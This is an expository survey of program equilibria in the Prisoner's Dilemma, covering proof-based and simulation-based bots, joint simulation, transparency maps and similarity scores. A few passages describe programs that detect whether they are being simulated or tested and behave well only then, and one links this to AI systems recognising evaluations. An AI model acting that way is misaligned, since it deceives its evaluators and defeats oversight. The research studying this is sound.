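CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection") defects only if it finds a proof of at most k characters that the opponent will defect against it. It therefore never exploits an opponent, but opponents can exploit it. With a limit of ten characters, it can't prove that DefectBot will defect, so it cooperates and gets −1, whereas with a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, it finds the proof and defects.

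Two CupodBots with high limits defect on each other, even though each cooperates by default. A proof that both will defect would make both defect, so by the bounded theorem such a proof exists. The same argument, with the actions exchanged, shows why two DupocBots cooperate even though each demands proof first.

Critch and colleagues show that similar results hold for some other rules. A program they call CIMCIC cooperates if it proves that its own cooperation would imply the opponent's, and it cooperates with copies of itself and with DupocBot. Programs that randomize can also reach mutual cooperation. Suppose each program cooperates with probability 0.9 if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate with at least that probability. Then both cooperate at least 80% of the time, or 81% if their random choices are independent.

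They suggest that organisations could use the same logic. Two firms might adopt a policy of cooperating once they know that the other will, inspect each other's rules and staff, and sign a statement that both are going to cooperate. Their policies, rather than a contract, would make the statement true. Similarly, two firms that cooperate only because they understand little about each other might start to defect if they disclosed more. Barasz and colleagues are more cautious. They think governments and companies resemble the programs they study more than individual people do, but don't think that the results carry over straightforwardly. A firm's policy is much harder to verify than a line of code, and its managers can change their minds after the inspection.

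### Exchanging the two actions

Critch and colleagues conjectured that when DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. The programs look like mirror images, so one would expect them to take opposite actions, and DupocBot would have to be the one that defects because no opponent can exploit it. But they noted a gap in this argument. The words "cooperate" and "defect" are swapped between the two programs' code, but both programs use the same proof checker, which might treat the two words differently. One statement might then have a short proof while its mirror image has only a long one.

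Duclaux and colleagues close the gap by specifying a proof system in which the symmetry is exact. They add two symbols to PA, one for each action, and a single axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. Exchanging the two symbols throughout a valid proof gives a valid proof with the same number of characters. A search therefore succeeds if and only if the mirror-image search does.

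Suppose DupocBot and CupodBot have the same limit k, and that DupocBot plays a and CupodBot plays b against each other. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in both programs turns each program into the other and reverses the action each one plays. The original DupocBot is now a CupodBot and plays the opposite of a. But a CupodBot facing a DupocBot plays b, so b is the opposite of a, and one program cooperates while the other defects. Soundness prevents DupocBot from cooperating with a defector, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. In the running example, DupocBot gets 1.5 and CupodBot −1.

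This settles the question for one carefully chosen proof system. If a system gave the two actions different names, such as the numbers 0 and 1, the proofs could differ in length and the argument would not apply directly.

Duclaux and colleagues also correct an example by Critch and colleagues. DIMCID defects if it proves the statement "if I cooperate, the opponent defects". The original paper presented it as easy to see that DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot, which never defects. However, an "if" statement in logic is true whenever its first part is false, so a proof that DIMCID defects would also prove the statement and make DIMCID defect. This again meets the condition for Löb's theorem, so there is a proof that DIMCID defects, whatever the opponent does. With a high enough limit, DIMCID therefore behaves exactly like DefectBot. This also settles another open problem by showing that DupocBot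 and DIMCID must both defect when they play each other.

Researchers in logic and game theory had thus overlooked this consequence of a program that takes one line to describe. To avoid such errors, Duclaux and colleagues wrote their theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Language models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines, and the work took about two months. The checker accepts only valid proofs, so it makes no difference who wrote them. Readers still have to check that ten basic definitions express what the authors intended.

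About 96,000 of these lines prove that the proof system can check its own proofs without making them too much longer. Critch and colleagues had assumed this, with the length growing in proportion to the original proof. Duclaux and colleagues prove only that the length grows no faster than a polynomial of degree 16, but this is enough for the bounded version of Löb's theorem.

### Proving that a search fails

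For a set of twelve programs, Duclaux and colleagues determine the outcome of 69 of the 78 possible pairings, including those of a program with a copy of itself. In the other nine, a program has to prove that an opponent's search fails, and nobody knows whether a short enough proof exists.

A proof that a search fails can be longer than any proof the search covers. For example, suppose a program searches for a proof, of at most k characters, that it will defect on its own copy. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If the search succeeded, the program would cooperate and the proof would be wrong. A sound proof system can't prove false statements, so the search fails and the program defects. "This program defects" is therefore true, but every proof of it has more than k characters.

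Such proofs matter when one program's decision depends on another program's failed search. One of the twelve programs, CupodTrollBot, runs a search to check whether its opponent's code is identical to CupodBot's. It defects if the search succeeds and cooperates otherwise. Against DupocBot the search fails, so CupodTrollBot cooperates. DupocBot cooperates in return only if it can prove this within k characters, which requires proving that a search with the same limit fails. If DupocBot finds such a proof, both programs cooperate. Otherwise, DupocBot defects while CupodTrollBot cooperates.

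All nine cases depend on the length of the shortest proof that no derivation of at most n characters leads to a contradiction in the system. A proof always exists, because one can check every candidate derivation, but a proof of that kind would be extremely long. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the length must be at least n raised to some positive power. Nobody knows whether about n characters are enough. If they aren't, the searches in the nine cases fail.

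PrudentBot has the same difficulty. Its second check against FairBot requires a proof that FairBot's search fails, which is why it needs PA+1. Critch and colleagues asked whether a version with limited searches exists. Duclaux and colleagues constructed one that uses the same limit for both checks, but they couldn't determine whether it cooperates with its own copy or with DupocBot. It cooperates with both if short enough proofs exist and otherwise defects against both. It defects against CooperateBot in either case.

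A much higher limit for the second check might replace the stronger proof system. The program could then go through every candidate proof to show that the shorter search fails, though this would take an enormous amount of computation. So far, mutual cooperation has been proved for DupocBot but remains conditional for the limited PrudentBot.

### The cost of searching

Even DupocBot's search would take far too long if it checked texts in alphabetical order. With an alphabet of 100 characters, there are 10²⁰ ten-character texts, and each additional character multiplies that number by 100. A computer checking a billion texts per second would need about 3,000 years for the ten-character texts alone, which are too short to contain a useful proof.

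Under Fortnow's rule, which lowers players' payoffs as they use more computation, these searches would lose players more than they gain by cooperating. Even if each step lowered the payoff by only one part in a trillion, 10²⁰ steps would leave practically nothing of the payoff of 1, while DefectBot needs hardly any steps.

Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem doesn't depend on the order in which a program checks candidate proofs. If both programs start with the known proof that two DupocBots cooperate, they finish in a fraction of a second. In practice, each program would need a proof adapted to its opponent's code, and Critch and colleagues expect that the search methods in existing proof software could find it. They conjecture that two DupocBots could cooperate in this way on an ordinary computer.

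This works well for programs written with each other in mind, but less well for strangers' programs. The more the programs differ, the less likely a stored proof is to fit, and Critch and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off between flexibility and speed. A common format for programs and proofs would help, but players would have to agree on it beforehand, as they do with CliqueBot. The format could be much looser than CliqueBot's standard, because programs that follow it could still differ in many ways.

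A known proof also doesn't help when the opponent won't cooperate. DupocBot can stop early if it finds a proof that the opponent will defect, since a sound system can't also prove that the opponent will cooperate. But if the opponent's code is too complicated for either proof, DupocBot has to search up to its limit before it defects.

The conjecture about ordinary computers dates from 2022. Duclaux and colleagues still consider the proof searches impractical to run, and instead prove what the programs would do if somebody ran the searches. The theorems therefore show that differently written programs can cooperate in a single round, but not that strangers would have enough computing power to do it this way. Running the opponent's program usually takes much less computation than searching for a proof about it, as long as the two programs don't run each other forever.

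## Theorems on programs that run each other

### Grounded FairBot

Suppose Alice submits a program that runs Bob's program against her own and copies the resulting action. It cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot, without any proofs. But if Bob submits the same program, neither program ever chooses an action. Alice's program starts Bob's and waits for its result, Bob's starts a new run of Alice's and waits for that result, and so on forever.

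In an interview with Filan (2026), in *49*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Oesterheld points out that copying would work if the players submitted their programs in turn. If Bob saw Alice's program before he wrote his own, he would do best to submit one that cooperates. In the program game, however, they submit at the same time. Oesterheld solved the problem by adding a random chance of cooperating outright:

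```
GroundedFairBot(opponent_code):
    with probability ε:
        cooperate
    otherwise:
        run opponent_code against my_code
        copy its action
```

Suppose both players submit this program with ε = 0.01. To choose Alice's move, the computer might go through these levels:

1. Alice's program draws a random number. With probability 0.99 it has to simulate, so it starts Bob's program.
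2. Bob's program also has to simulate, so it starts a new run of Alice's program.
3. This time, Alice's program draws the 1% chance and cooperates.

Bob's program at level 2 copies this action, and Alice's program at level 1 copies Bob's. The chain can only stop with cooperation, so the result would be the same if it stopped at any other level. Two grounded FairBots therefore always cooperate, even though each uses random numbers.

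Let L be the average number of levels, including the first. The first level always runs, and with probability 1 − ε the program starts another chain of the same average length. So L = 1 + (1 − ε)L, which gives L = 1/ε, or 100 levels when ε = 0.01. About 0.7% of chains have more than 500 levels, but the probability that a chain never stops is zero. Bob's move requires a second chain with its own random numbers. The chains also stop if only one of the two programs has a positive ε.

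### How large ε can be

Suppose Bob submits grounded FairBot and Alice submits DefectBot. Bob's program cooperates only when it doesn't simulate, so Alice gets 1.5 with probability ε and 0 otherwise. She would get 1 by submitting grounded FairBot, so defecting doesn't pay if 1.5ε ≤ 1. In general, the condition is

1 − ε ≥ g/(1 + g),

which is 1/3 in the running example. This is also the threshold for δ in the repeated game. There, δ is the chance of another round in which Bob can respond to Alice's action. Here, 1 − ε is the chance that his program looks at her action before it chooses.

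Alice could also submit a program that defects only some of the time. If it defects with probability d, Bob's program defects with probability (1 − ε)d. The two programs draw their random numbers independently, so Alice's average payoff is

1 − [(1 − ε)(1 + l) − g]·d + (1 − ε)(l − g)·d².

When g ≤ l, the last term is zero or positive, so the graph of this payoff is a straight line or curves upwards. Its highest point is therefore at one of the ends, where Alice never defects or always does. Mixed deviations do no better than these, so it is enough to rule out DefectBot as a profitable deviation. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives the same limit, ε ≤ 2/3, for a Prisoner's Dilemma whose payoffs rescale to g = l = 0.5.

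When g > l, the graph curves downwards and occasional defection can be the best deviation. If Alice defects in 1% of cases, she gains 0.01g, while Bob's program defects in (1 − ε)% of cases, each of which lowers her payoff by 1 + l. Occasional defection therefore doesn't pay if

1 − ε ≥ g/(1 + l).

With the swapped numbers, g = 1 and l = 0.5, this means ε can be at most 1/3, although ε = 1/2 would be low enough to deter DefectBot. At ε = 1/2, a program that always defects gets exactly 1, but one that defects half the time gets 1.0625. Some positive ε is low enough whenever g < 1 + l, the usual condition for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Here g > l only lowers the limit on ε, whereas with first-order records it can rule out cooperation altogether.

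The calculation assumes that Alice's program can't detect whether it is choosing her real move or running inside Bob's program. Otherwise, it could cooperate in simulations and defect in reality, which would give her 1.5. In the program game, it receives the same input in both cases, namely Bob's code and some random numbers. A real computer would also have to hide other clues, such as the time or the amount of memory in use.

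A higher ε shortens the chain but makes the program easier to exploit. With ε = 0.1, the chain has ten levels on average, and when DefectBot plays grounded FairBot, DefectBot gets 0.15 and grounded FairBot gets −0.1. FairBot and DupocBot never cooperate with a defector, but they need proofs. Cooper and colleagues note that proving what a large neural network will do may be impossible, whereas simulating it only requires running it.

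Grounded FairBot also cooperates with proof-based programs, so two strangers can cooperate even if one relies on simulation and the other on proofs. If DupocBot cooperates with grounded FairBot, then grounded FairBot cooperates too, either outright or by copying DupocBot's move. A proof that grounded FairBot cooperates would make DupocBot cooperate, which in turn would make grounded FairBot cooperate. This is the condition for Löb's theorem, so such a proof exists. PrudentBot needs a small change because grounded FairBot occasionally cooperates with DefectBot. Oesterheld's version of PrudentBot requires opponents to defect against DefectBot with at least a given probability, which must be no higher than 1 − ε.

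Like FairBot, grounded FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, which it could exploit. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld replies that someone may have submitted CooperateBot for a strategic reason. For example, Bob could choose at random from a list of programs that starts with CooperateBot. The second program cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with CooperateBot, the third only with those that cooperate with the second, and so on. If Alice's program exploits CooperateBot, the second program won't cooperate with it. This argument justifies cooperating with a CooperateBot that a strategist might have written, but not with a stone that has "cooperate" painted on it.

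### Turning repeated-game strategies into programs

Grounded FairBot is a one-shot version of tit-for-tat, the strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous action. The level at which the chain stops corresponds to the first round, when there is no earlier action to copy. Each level above it corresponds to one more round.

Oesterheld generalises this to any repeated-game strategy that consists of a first action and a rule for responding to the opponent's last action. The program plays the first action with probability ε. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program and applies the rule to the resulting action. In games with several degrees of cooperation, for example, the rule could be to cooperate slightly more than the opponent just did.

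The resulting program inherits properties of the strategy, including its exploitability, which is how much more an opponent can get than the player who uses the strategy. In the repeated running example, a player who always defects against tit-for-tat gets 1.5 in the first round and 0 afterwards, while tit-for-tat gets −1 and then 0. Their average payoffs per round are 1.5(1 − δ) and −(1 − δ). When a program that always defects plays Grounded FairBot, the payoffs are the same with ε in place of 1 − δ.

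The condition for g > l also carries over. Against tit-for-tat, a player can defect once and then cooperate again. She gains g when she defects, but loses 1 + l in the next round, when she cooperates and her opponent defects. She ends up no better off if δ ≥ g/(1 + l).

The method leaves out every strategy that needs a longer memory. Permanent punishment depends on all earlier rounds, but a grounded program has access to only one action. Another well-known strategy repeats its own last action if the opponent cooperated and switches if the opponent defected. Filan observes that this strategy doesn't fit either, because the program would also need its own previous action.

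### Simulating both players together

Alice's and Bob's programs run separate chains, which usually have different lengths, so it is hard for them to take turns. In the earlier game, two players can fight for a prize of 10 or give it up, and both get 2 if they both fight. The players might agree that Alice fights after an even number of simulations and Bob after an odd number. But if her chain has 40 simulations and his has 73, both fight.

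*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) avoids this problem with a device that simulates both players together. Before the players act, the device simulates their whole situation with probability p. The simulation includes the device itself, so the simulated players may first see a simulation of their own. At each level, both players see what happened in all the simulations below them and then choose their actions. Only the real players' actions determine the payoffs.

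The simulations have to be nested. If the device ran a single simulation without another device inside it, anyone who saw a result would know that she was real and that nobody would respond to her action, so she would defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

With nesting, the game is equivalent to a repeated game with δ = p, meaning that every combination of strategies gives each player the same expected payoff in both games. The payoff in the repeated game is the average per round, with the usual discounting. The proof by Kovarik and colleagues has two steps.

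First, suppose a repeated game continues with probability p after each round, and the players are paid only for the last round, without being told which round that is. The game ends after exactly k rounds with probability pᵏ⁻¹(1 − p). Round k has the same weight in the average payoff of the ordinary repeated game, so expected payoffs are the same in both games.

Second, the deepest simulation finishes first, so its players have seen no earlier actions, just like players in round one of a repeated game. The players one level above them have seen one earlier result, and so on up to the real players, who play the last round. Joint simulation is therefore the same as the repeated game when only the last round's payoffs count.

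The equivalence covers expected payoffs but not their distribution. Suppose p = 0.99 and Alice always defects, while Bob uses permanent punishment. In the repeated game, Alice gets 1.5 in the first round and nothing afterwards, for an average of 0.015. With joint simulation, she gets 1.5 if the device doesn't run a simulation, which happens 1% of the time, and 0 otherwise. Her expected payoff is again 0.015.

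Since the expected payoffs are the same, the Nash equilibria are too, and the folk theorem applies for any number of players. In the prize game, the players can now take turns because they always see the same number of simulations. With p = 0.99, Alice gets 5.025 on average and Bob gets 4.975. The players don't need to be patient, since whoever builds the device chooses p.

The condition for cooperation looks the same to a player inside the game. Whatever she has seen, she is n levels below reality with probability pⁿ(1 − p), so the chance that she is real is 1 − p. If she is real, defecting on a cooperator gains her g. If she is simulated, the real players will see the defection and punish it, which costs her 1. Under permanent punishment, defecting doesn't pay if

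(1 − p)·g ≤ p, or p ≥ g/(1 + g).

Philosophers disagree about how to assign probabilities to one's own location in such cases, but Kovarik and colleagues show that two of the three main methods give this result. Problems arise when a player could be at several points in the same sequence and can't tell them apart. Here, she can tell apart all the points at which she has to act by the number of simulations below her.

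A fixed limit on the number of simulations causes the same problem as a known last round. If the device can run at most three simulations, a player who sees three results knows she is real and defects, and cooperation then unravels at every other level. In some other base games, players can cooperate more even with a known last round, and joint simulation would still help in those.

Kovarik and colleagues also describe a way to build such a device. In their example, Alice and Bob are each willing to donate to a charity if the other does. They authorise a third person, Cecile, to donate up to $100,000 for each of them, and both submit a program that turns a list of earlier results into an amount. Cecile runs the nested simulations on her computer and pays only the amounts from the top level. A program that receives only a list of numbers can't detect whether it is running at the top level.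 If the programs had to make the payments through their owners' bank accounts, Cecile would need convincing copies of the banks' online systems for the simulations.

As in the repeated game, some equilibria are unfair. One player could threaten to punish the other forever unless he lets her defect whenever the number of simulations is a multiple of ten. Kovarik and colleagues expect the device to leave everyone better off in practice, because players must agree to use it. That requirement protects a player only if she knows which equilibrium to expect before she agrees.

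### Paying to simulate

The results so far assume that running a simulation doesn't lower a player's payoff. If it does, even slightly, two grounded FairBots are no longer an equilibrium. When Bob submits grounded FairBot, Alice can submit CooperateBot, which also gets 1 without running a simulation. Bob then does better with DefectBot. Takahashi's equilibrium for first-order records has a similar weakness.

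Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, study what happens when one player can give up some of her payoff to find out what the other will do. They assume that she then makes her best reply. The information is useless to her in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the best reply is always to defect. It can help when cooperation is the best reply to cooperation and the only obstacle is a lack of trust.

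In the main example, Alice has $100,000 and could let a company's AI system manage it. If the company is honest, she and the company make a $50,000 profit and split it equally. But the company could instruct the system to take all $150,000, so Alice keeps her money in the bank. Now suppose the company shares some of the code, and Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to find out what the system will do.

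In one equilibrium, the company cheats 7% of the time. Alice simulates with probability 5/6 and trusts the company blindly with probability 1/6. Each is then indifferent:

- If Alice trusts blindly, she loses $100,000 in 7% of cases, an average of $7,000. This is exactly what a simulation costs.
- If the company cheats, it gets $150,000 one time in six, an average of $25,000. This is exactly what it gets by being honest.

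On average, Alice gains $16,250 and the company $25,000 compared with no deal. Some cheating has to remain, because Alice would stop paying for simulations if the company were always honest. In another equilibrium, the company usually cheats and Alice never invests.

If simulation becomes cheaper, the company cheats less often, but Alice simulates just as often. Her probability of 5/6 keeps the company indifferent between cheating and not cheating, whatever simulation costs her. At a cost of $1,000, the company cheats 1% of the time. Above $20,000, simulation costs too much to support a deal.

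Kovařík and colleagues show that simulation makes both players better off in a general class of such trust games, but it can harm the player who simulates. In the following game, Alice chooses the row and Bob chooses the column. Alice's payoff is listed first in each cell.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, Bob chooses left, which is better for him whatever Alice does. Alice's best reply is down, so she gets 2 and Bob gets 1. If Bob is certain that she will simulate him, he can choose right instead, because her best reply is then up. Bob then gets 2 and Alice gets 1. In games where cooperation depends on the simulated player's privacy, simulation can make both players worse off.

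### Three or more players

Grounded FairBot runs one other program. If a three-player version ran both opponents with probability 1 − ε, each run would start 2(1 − ε) new runs on average. When ε = 0.01, that average is 1.98, so the expected number of runs nearly doubles at each level. A formula from Cooper and colleagues then gives a probability of only about 1% that the program ever stops.

A program could simulate just one opponent, chosen at random. This works in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which each cooperator adds 1 to everyone's payoff and each defector keeps 2 for herself. If every program copies the player it simulates, cooperation is an equilibrium for ε up to 1/3. The programs only need to detect that somebody defected, because the punishment affects everyone.

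In other games, the punisher has to know who defected first. Cooper and colleagues give an example in which Bob and Carol can each give 3 to everyone, including themselves, or keep 8. Alice can only move 3 from one of them to the other. If Bob's program defects when hers simulates it, Bob may have cheated, or his program may have simulated Carol's and responded to her defection. Alice can't tell whom to punish, and no version of her program that simulates one opponent at random solves this problem.

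Their solution is to fix the length of the chain before running anything. Each program receives a list of random numbers between 0 and 1 and counts how many it has to read before it finds one below ε. This count is its time step. At time step 0, it acts immediately. Otherwise, it runs all the programs, including its own, at each earlier time step. It does this by removing numbers from the start of the list before passing it on, which lowers the time step of the programs that receive it. All the runs therefore stop. The program sees the whole history of a simulated repeated game rather than just one action, so Alice can now see who defected first.

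The method needs to avoid repeating work. At time step 10, three such programs would cause about a million runs, since the number of runs quadruples with each step. Only 30 of these runs are distinct, one for each program at each earlier step. If the computer stores each result and reuses it, the average running time is finite and grows only polynomially in 1/ε. Without storage, the average is infinite when ε is small, even though the programs always stop.

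In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld suggests an even shorter way for two grounded FairBots. A program that recognises its opponent as another grounded FairBot could draw the length of the chain directly, without running the levels. Even the length is irrelevant here, because copying "cooperate" any number of times gives "cooperate".

### Shared and separate random numbers

The payoffs these programs can reach depend on whether they all receive the same random numbers. For programs that do, Cooper and colleagues prove a full folk theorem with any number of players. The programs can reach any payoffs that the players could get by randomising jointly, as long as each player gets strictly more than her minmax payoff. This includes outcomes in which players take turns, which Tennenholtz's programs can't reach.

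The programs also have private random numbers, which could let a player hide a deviation. To prevent this, a simulation returns a special symbol instead of an action if the simulated program has used private random numbers. The other programs can then punish this like any other deviation.

If each program has only its own random numbers, the full folk theorem fails. Cooper and colleagues show this with a game in which three pirates have stolen 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects can take 14, and those who cooperate then get nothing. If two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9 whatever the third does, but a single lawyer can't stop a defector. If all three defect, only the first two in order get anything.

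Two pirates can keep the third from getting more than 9, so Tennenholtz's theorem allows an equilibrium in which all three cooperate. But suppose they submit the programs with time steps and separate random numbers, and the first pirate changes his so that it defects if a certain number further down its list is below 3/4. When the second pirate's program simulates the first's, it passes on its own list, so every simulation uses the same number from that list. In a quarter of cases that number is at least 3/4, and the second pirate's program misses the defection completely. The same is true of the third pirate's program, independently of the second's.

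The two pirates therefore hire lawyers together with probability 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16, and the first pirate gets 9. Otherwise he gets 14 three-quarters of the time and 10 the rest of the time, an average of 13. His overall average is 9/16 × 9 + 7/16 × 13 = 10.75, more than the 10 he gets by cooperating. If the others respond by defecting instead, he gets about 10.66. With shared random numbers, the other two would detect his defection at the same time and could hire their lawyers together.

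Separate random numbers are enough in games where each player's action adds a fixed amount to everyone's payoff, whatever the others do. The Prisoner's Dilemma with g = l is one such game. The example with Alice, Bob and Carol is another, and cooperation is an equilibrium there if ε is below 1/6. In these games, the programs can reach every payoff that players can get by randomising independently, again provided that each player gets strictly more than her minmax payoff.

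### The order of simulated moves

Players in a program game choose their programs at the same time, but simulation puts those programs in an order. Cooper and colleagues show that this holds for all programs that use an opponent's code only by running it. Each such program has a time step equal to the greatest depth of its simulations, and it can respond only to deviations at earlier time steps.

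This order explains why no simulation-based program solves the pirates' problem without shared random numbers. Let the cut-off be the latest time step that the first pirate reaches at least three-quarters of the time, and suppose he defects whenever he reaches it. To deter him, the second pirate's time step must be later than the cut-off at least three-quarters of the time. But the second pirate could defect in those cases, so the first pirate's time step must often be later still, which contradicts the choice of cut-off.

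But programs don't all have to use the same time steps, and in some games it is better if they don't. Suppose Alice has $3, which she can keep or send to Bob. If she sends it, it doubles to $6, and Bob can keep it all or return $4. Cooper and colleagues show that their standard programs can't sustain an equilibrium in which Alice always sends the money and Bob always returns $4.

But Bob can submit a program that returns $4 without simulating anything. Alice's program can then run his as often as she likes without starting a loop. If it ran his program only once, Bob could switch to one that keeps everything a quarter of the time. Alice would still send the money three-quarters of the time, and he would average $2.25 instead of $2.

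If her program runs his twice, with separate random numbers, and sends the money only if his program returns it both times, Bob no longer gains by cheating some of the time. A program that keeps everything a quarter of the time would pass both checks in only 9/16 of cases and earn about $1.69 on average. No other frequency of cheating gives Bob more than $2. It is still an open question which payoffs simulation can reach without shared random numbers.

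## Theorems and conjectures on partial views

### Histories and code

If Carol knows the rule Alice follows, Alice's full history is as good as her code for predicting her next move. In equilibrium, Carol knows the rule, because each player correctly expects the others to follow their equilibrium strategies. The history must include everything the rule depends on, so a list of Alice's own actions isn't enough if she responds to her partners' records.

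If Carol doesn't know what rules two players follow, she can't always predict their behavior from their histories. Suppose Alice's program always cooperates, while Dan's cooperates for 100 rounds and defects from then on. After 50 rounds their histories are identical, so Carol can't tell from them which player will defect in round 101, though she could tell from their code.

Programs can also differ in situations that may never arise. A rule that responds only to a partner's last three actions must choose whether to cooperate or defect after each of eight possible sequences, so there are 2⁸ = 256 such rules. If Alice has only met partners who cooperated three times in a row, her history shows just one of her eight responses, and 128 rules remain possible. Half of them would punish a partner who had defected three times.

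### A conjecture about limited views

With a full view of histories or code, players can sustain almost any outcome, good or bad. They might do better with a limited view, though this is only an informal conjecture. In the population game, for example, they could see only a fixed-size part of a partner's history. Alternatively, each player could submit a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states, that reads the partner's history and outputs its final state. An automaton could also read source code. Finally, players could see everything but have limited memory.

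The hope is that players who learn under such limits would reach a Pareto-efficient outcome, one in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this would rule out universal defection. Players would still need more memory the longer they live, because a fixed memory can't store probabilities precisely enough to learn the best strategy. Memory proportional to log(1/(1 − γ)) might be enough, since learning largely consists of counting evidence. Counting to 100, the average lifespan at γ = 0.99, takes seven bits, and counting to 1,000 takes ten.

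The conjecture has no proof or precise statement. It doesn't specify how the players learn, how much memory they should have or exactly what they would achieve.

A limited view can't by itself rule out defection as an equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues prove that every pure-strategy equilibrium of the base game remains an equilibrium under every partial view they consider, as it does when programs see each other's full code. Universal defection is also an equilibrium in Heller and Mohlin's model, however many past actions players sample. If the conjecture is true, the reason must therefore be how players learn or which strategies they can use.

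A later proposal describes such a learning process, but for players with fixed partners. Each player has a finite list of hypotheses about how the others will respond to her. She chooses the most promising one that fits what she has seen so far, plays her best reply to it and chooses again if it proves false. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players start by trying to exploit each other. When this fails, they gradually lower their demands, ideally until both accept mutual cooperation.

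Part of this proposal has been proved. If one of a player's hypotheses is true and she is patient enough, her average payoff exceeds or comes arbitrarily close to what that hypothesis guarantees her. The proof assumes that she can always recover from an experiment, which excludes opponents who punish forever. Efficiency remains a conjecture, with an exception even for two players in which one gets only her minmax payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if one player lowers her demands much faster than the other, both will probably end up defecting. With three or more players, the process can also end in one outcome when another would be better for everyone.

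The proposal doesn't settle the question for strangers. Two fixed partners who find an efficient pattern can keep to it, but players in the population game meet somebody new in every round, so extending the result to them would take a new idea.

### Transparency maps

To prove theorems about partial views, one first has to define them. Duclaux and colleagues use a transparency map, a rule that says what belief about the opponent's program a player's program receives. A belief here is a list of probabilities, one for each program the opponent might have submitted. If Alice submits P and Bob submits Q, then

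- Alice's program receives the belief τ_A(Q) and plays P(τ_A(Q)),
- Bob's program receives the belief τ_B(P) and plays Q(τ_B(P)).

The players choose from a finite set of programs, which includes, for each action, a program that always plays it. With full transparency, τ_B(P) assigns probability 1 to P, as in the ordinary program game. If τ_B(P) is the same for every P, Bob's program gets no information about Alice's. In an intermediate case, it might get only the name of the company that wrote Alice's program and assign equal probability to each of that company's programs.

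The definition doesn't require the belief to be accurate, so a version of DupocBot that acts on beliefs can be exploited. Even though its proofs are correct, it may prove that a program other than its actual opponent cooperates.

What matters for cooperation is whether a player can change her behaviour without changing what the other player's program sees. Alice has undetectable deviations if, for every program P she might submit, every belief μ her program might receive and every action x, there is a program R such that

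1. R looks the same as P to Bob, so τ_B(R) = τ_B(P), and
2. R plays x when it receives μ.

If both players have undetectable deviations, the only outcomes of program equilibria in which nobody randomises are the Nash equilibria of the base game. To prove this, take any such equilibrium (P, Q), in which Alice plays a and Bob plays b. Let x be a best reply to b for Alice, and let μ be the belief her program receives about Q. By assumption, some program R looks like P to Bob and plays x when it receives μ. If Alice submits R, Bob's program receives the same belief as before and still plays b, so she gets the payoff of x against b. She can't gain by switching, because (P, Q) is an equilibrium, so a must already be a best reply to b. The same argument shows that b is a best reply to a, so (a, b) is a Nash equilibrium of the base game.

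Conversely, the players can still reach any such equilibrium of the base game by submitting programs that always play a and b.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players defect in every such equilibrium even if only one of them has undetectable deviations. If Alice does, the first half of the proof shows that she defects. Bob then gets −l if he cooperates and can get 0 by submitting DefectBot, so he defects too.

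Undetectable deviations require a fairly coarse view. In a game with two actions, every program must look the same as at least one other. With eight programs, for example, the opponent can form at most four different beliefs. The theorem doesn't determine how much players cooperate when the view is finer. Duclaux and colleagues investigated that question in simulations and found full cooperation above a threshold level of transparency.

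The theorem applies, for example, when Bob can't read Alice's program but sees how it responds to 20 test inputs, none of which it will receive in the real game. Alice can change its response to the real input without changing the 20 test responses. If Bob's program cooperates after 20 cooperative responses, she gets 1.5 by defecting. A thousand known inputs would be no better, because she could prepare for those too. Duclaux and colleagues compare this with the concern that AI systems might recognise when they are being evaluated and behave differently at other times.

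A single test can be enough if Alice's program can't distinguish it from the real game. Suppose Bob's program runs hers on a test input drawn at random from the same source as the real one, and cooperates only if hers does on the test. If her program defects on half of all inputs, it passes half the time. Alice then averages 1.25 when it passes and −0.5 when it fails, or 0.375 overall, whereas a program that always cooperates gets 1. Grounded FairBot works for the same reason.

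Alice's record is also a set of known responses. She can defect today whatever it shows, so Carol can't deter her in a single round. The record deters her only because today's action will be added to it.

### A similarity score

Even a single number can make deviations detectable. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies programs that receive only a score for how much they differ from each other. A mediator might supply the score, or the programs might be able to detect that they share a code base.

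In the main example, each player submits a threshold, and her program cooperates if the score it receives is no higher than this threshold. The score is the difference between the two thresholds plus a random number between 0 and 1, which the computer draws separately for each program. If both players choose a threshold of 1, the difference is 0, so both programs always cooperate.

Suppose Alice lowers her threshold to 0.9. The difference rises to 0.1, so Bob's program now defects 10% of the time. Alice's defects 20% of the time, because her threshold is lower and the score is higher. In general, if she lowers her threshold by d, where d is at most 1/2, her average payoff is

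1 − (1 + l − 2g)·d + 2(l − g)·d².

In the running example, this is 1 − d + d², or 0.91 when d = 0.1. A larger reduction doesn't help either, because her program then always defects and she gets 1.5(1 − d), which is at most 0.75. Raising the threshold only makes Bob defect more often. It is therefore an equilibrium for both players to set a threshold of 1. With the swapped numbers, g = 1 and l = 0.5, Alice raises her payoff to 1.04 by lowering her threshold by 0.1, and cooperation breaks down.

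With this score, small reductions don't pay if g < (1 + l)/2. The same limit applies to records that show only conflicts. In both cases, a defection can provoke at most about half a defection in response from the people whose reaction deters the cheat. Here, when Alice lowers her threshold, her program's defection increases by twice as much as Bob's.

The limit depends on the score. Oesterheld and colleagues show that a suitable score can support any outcome that gives each player at least her minmax payoff, even if the score can only be 0 or 1. Their construction assigns 0 if both players submit the prescribed programs and 1 if either deviates. Each prescribed program plays its part in the outcome if the score is 0 and punishes the other player if it is 1. This is CliqueBot with the comparison moved outside the program, so whoever calculates the score has the demanding task of checking both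 programs against the prescribed ones.

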